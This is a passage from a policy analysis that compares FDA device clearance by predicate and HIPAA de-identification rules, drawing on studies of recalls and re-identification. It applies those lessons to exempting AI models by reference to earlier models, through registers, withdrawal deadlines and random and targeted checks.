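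In September 2023, eight months after the two recall studies, the FDA issued draft guidance that advised manufacturers to choose predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, so the agency can use it to recommend better predicates but not to refuse bad ones. Krumholz had told Healthcare Purchasing News, in *Study finds unsafe medical devices gain FDA approval through legal loophole*, that the study was "not an FDA issue" but concerned the law behind the agency's decisions.

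The FDA also clears devices that contain AI, and recalls of these devices tend to come early. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers 903 such devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests time-limited clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A one-year limit would have come before more than half of the 43 recalls.

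### Health records with the identifiers removed

American health-privacy law allows both a fixed rule and individual judgement for the same purpose, so the two can be compared directly. The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share patient records freely once they no longer identify anyone. To qualify for the rule's safe harbour, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most of the postcode, and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. Alternatively, it can use expert determination, in which a statistician judges that the risk of identification is very small and documents why.

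The HIPAA safe harbour list works well for typical records. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating Re-identification Risks with Respect to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, estimated that 0.01% to 0.25% of a state's population would have a unique combination of the details that the safe harbour leaves in. For a looser category that keeps dates and more of the address, they estimated 10% to 60%. Kwok and Lafky (2011), in *Harder Than You Think*, tried to re-identify patients in 15,000 records and correctly identified two, or 0.013%.

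A small, detailed data set can carry a far higher risk of re-identification. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on records from a study of pollution in Californian homes. After redacting the records to the safe harbour's standard, the researchers correctly named about a quarter of the participants they tried to identify. They matched details of people's houses, which are not among the 18 identifiers, with public property records. The two attacks' success rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, though both data sets met the rule.

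The evidence for expert determination is thinner. In *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012) prepared insurance claims for a public competition and estimated the chance of identifying a patient at under 1%, against a limit of 5% they had set beforehand. But this figure is their own estimate, not the result of an attack. An earlier review by El Emam and other colleagues found 14 attacks of all kinds, with an average success rate of about 26%, but only two were on data that met a recognised standard. HIPAA doesn't require anyone to report which route they used or to test a sample afterwards, so after two decades there is no reliable comparison of the two routes' error rates.

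### What applies to AI models

The device studies were possible because the FDA publishes its clearances and recalls, but the researchers still needed a commercial database or text-extraction software to identify each device's predicates. The AI Office could make this work unnecessary by keeping a register of reference models and the models that depend on them. If Large lost its status, the register would show which models the six-month rule affected, including those several steps down a chain. It would also show how far the latest model had drifted from the one that outside evaluators tested.

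The same statistical comparison would not work for AI models, because there would be too few of them. Suppose that 20 excused models have a reference that was later withdrawn, 20 have a sound one, and the first group is 6.4 times as risky. If 2% of the second group cause a serious incident, the expected number of incidents is about 2.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Even three incidents in the first group and none in the second would be weak evidence, because if both groups were equally risky, three incidents would all fall in the first group about 12% of the time. Kadakia and colleagues had five years of recalls from a market with thousands of clearances a year, and by the time anyone collected that much data on AI models, those models would be long out of use.

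A six-month deadline may be short for an implant, but an AI developer may release two or three models in that time, each excused by comparison with the same discredited reference. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in a day, whereas surgeons may never be able to remove a mesh safely. A model whose parameters anyone can download may likewise be impossible to withdraw. A shorter deadline therefore makes sense for models on the company's servers, but the checks on downloadable models have to come before release.

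The health-privacy record also shows a limit of random checks, because attackers do not choose data sets at random. Similarly, a criminal will look for the one excused model that is good at breaking into computers, and the average over a random sample is a poor guide to that model. A regulator should therefore add targeted checks on models with unusual training data, new tools or complaints against them, and keep the two sets of results separate.

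If only 15 models a year qualify by comparison, a regulator can briefly check all of them by rerunning a few of the developer's tests and asking for any results left out of the claim. It could then fully evaluate three of them, picked at random. At the example's €1 million each, these evaluations would cost about a fifth of what the exemptions save, if each exemption avoided a whole review. The code's exemptions save less because they mainly remove outside evaluation, so the checks would take a larger share of the savings.
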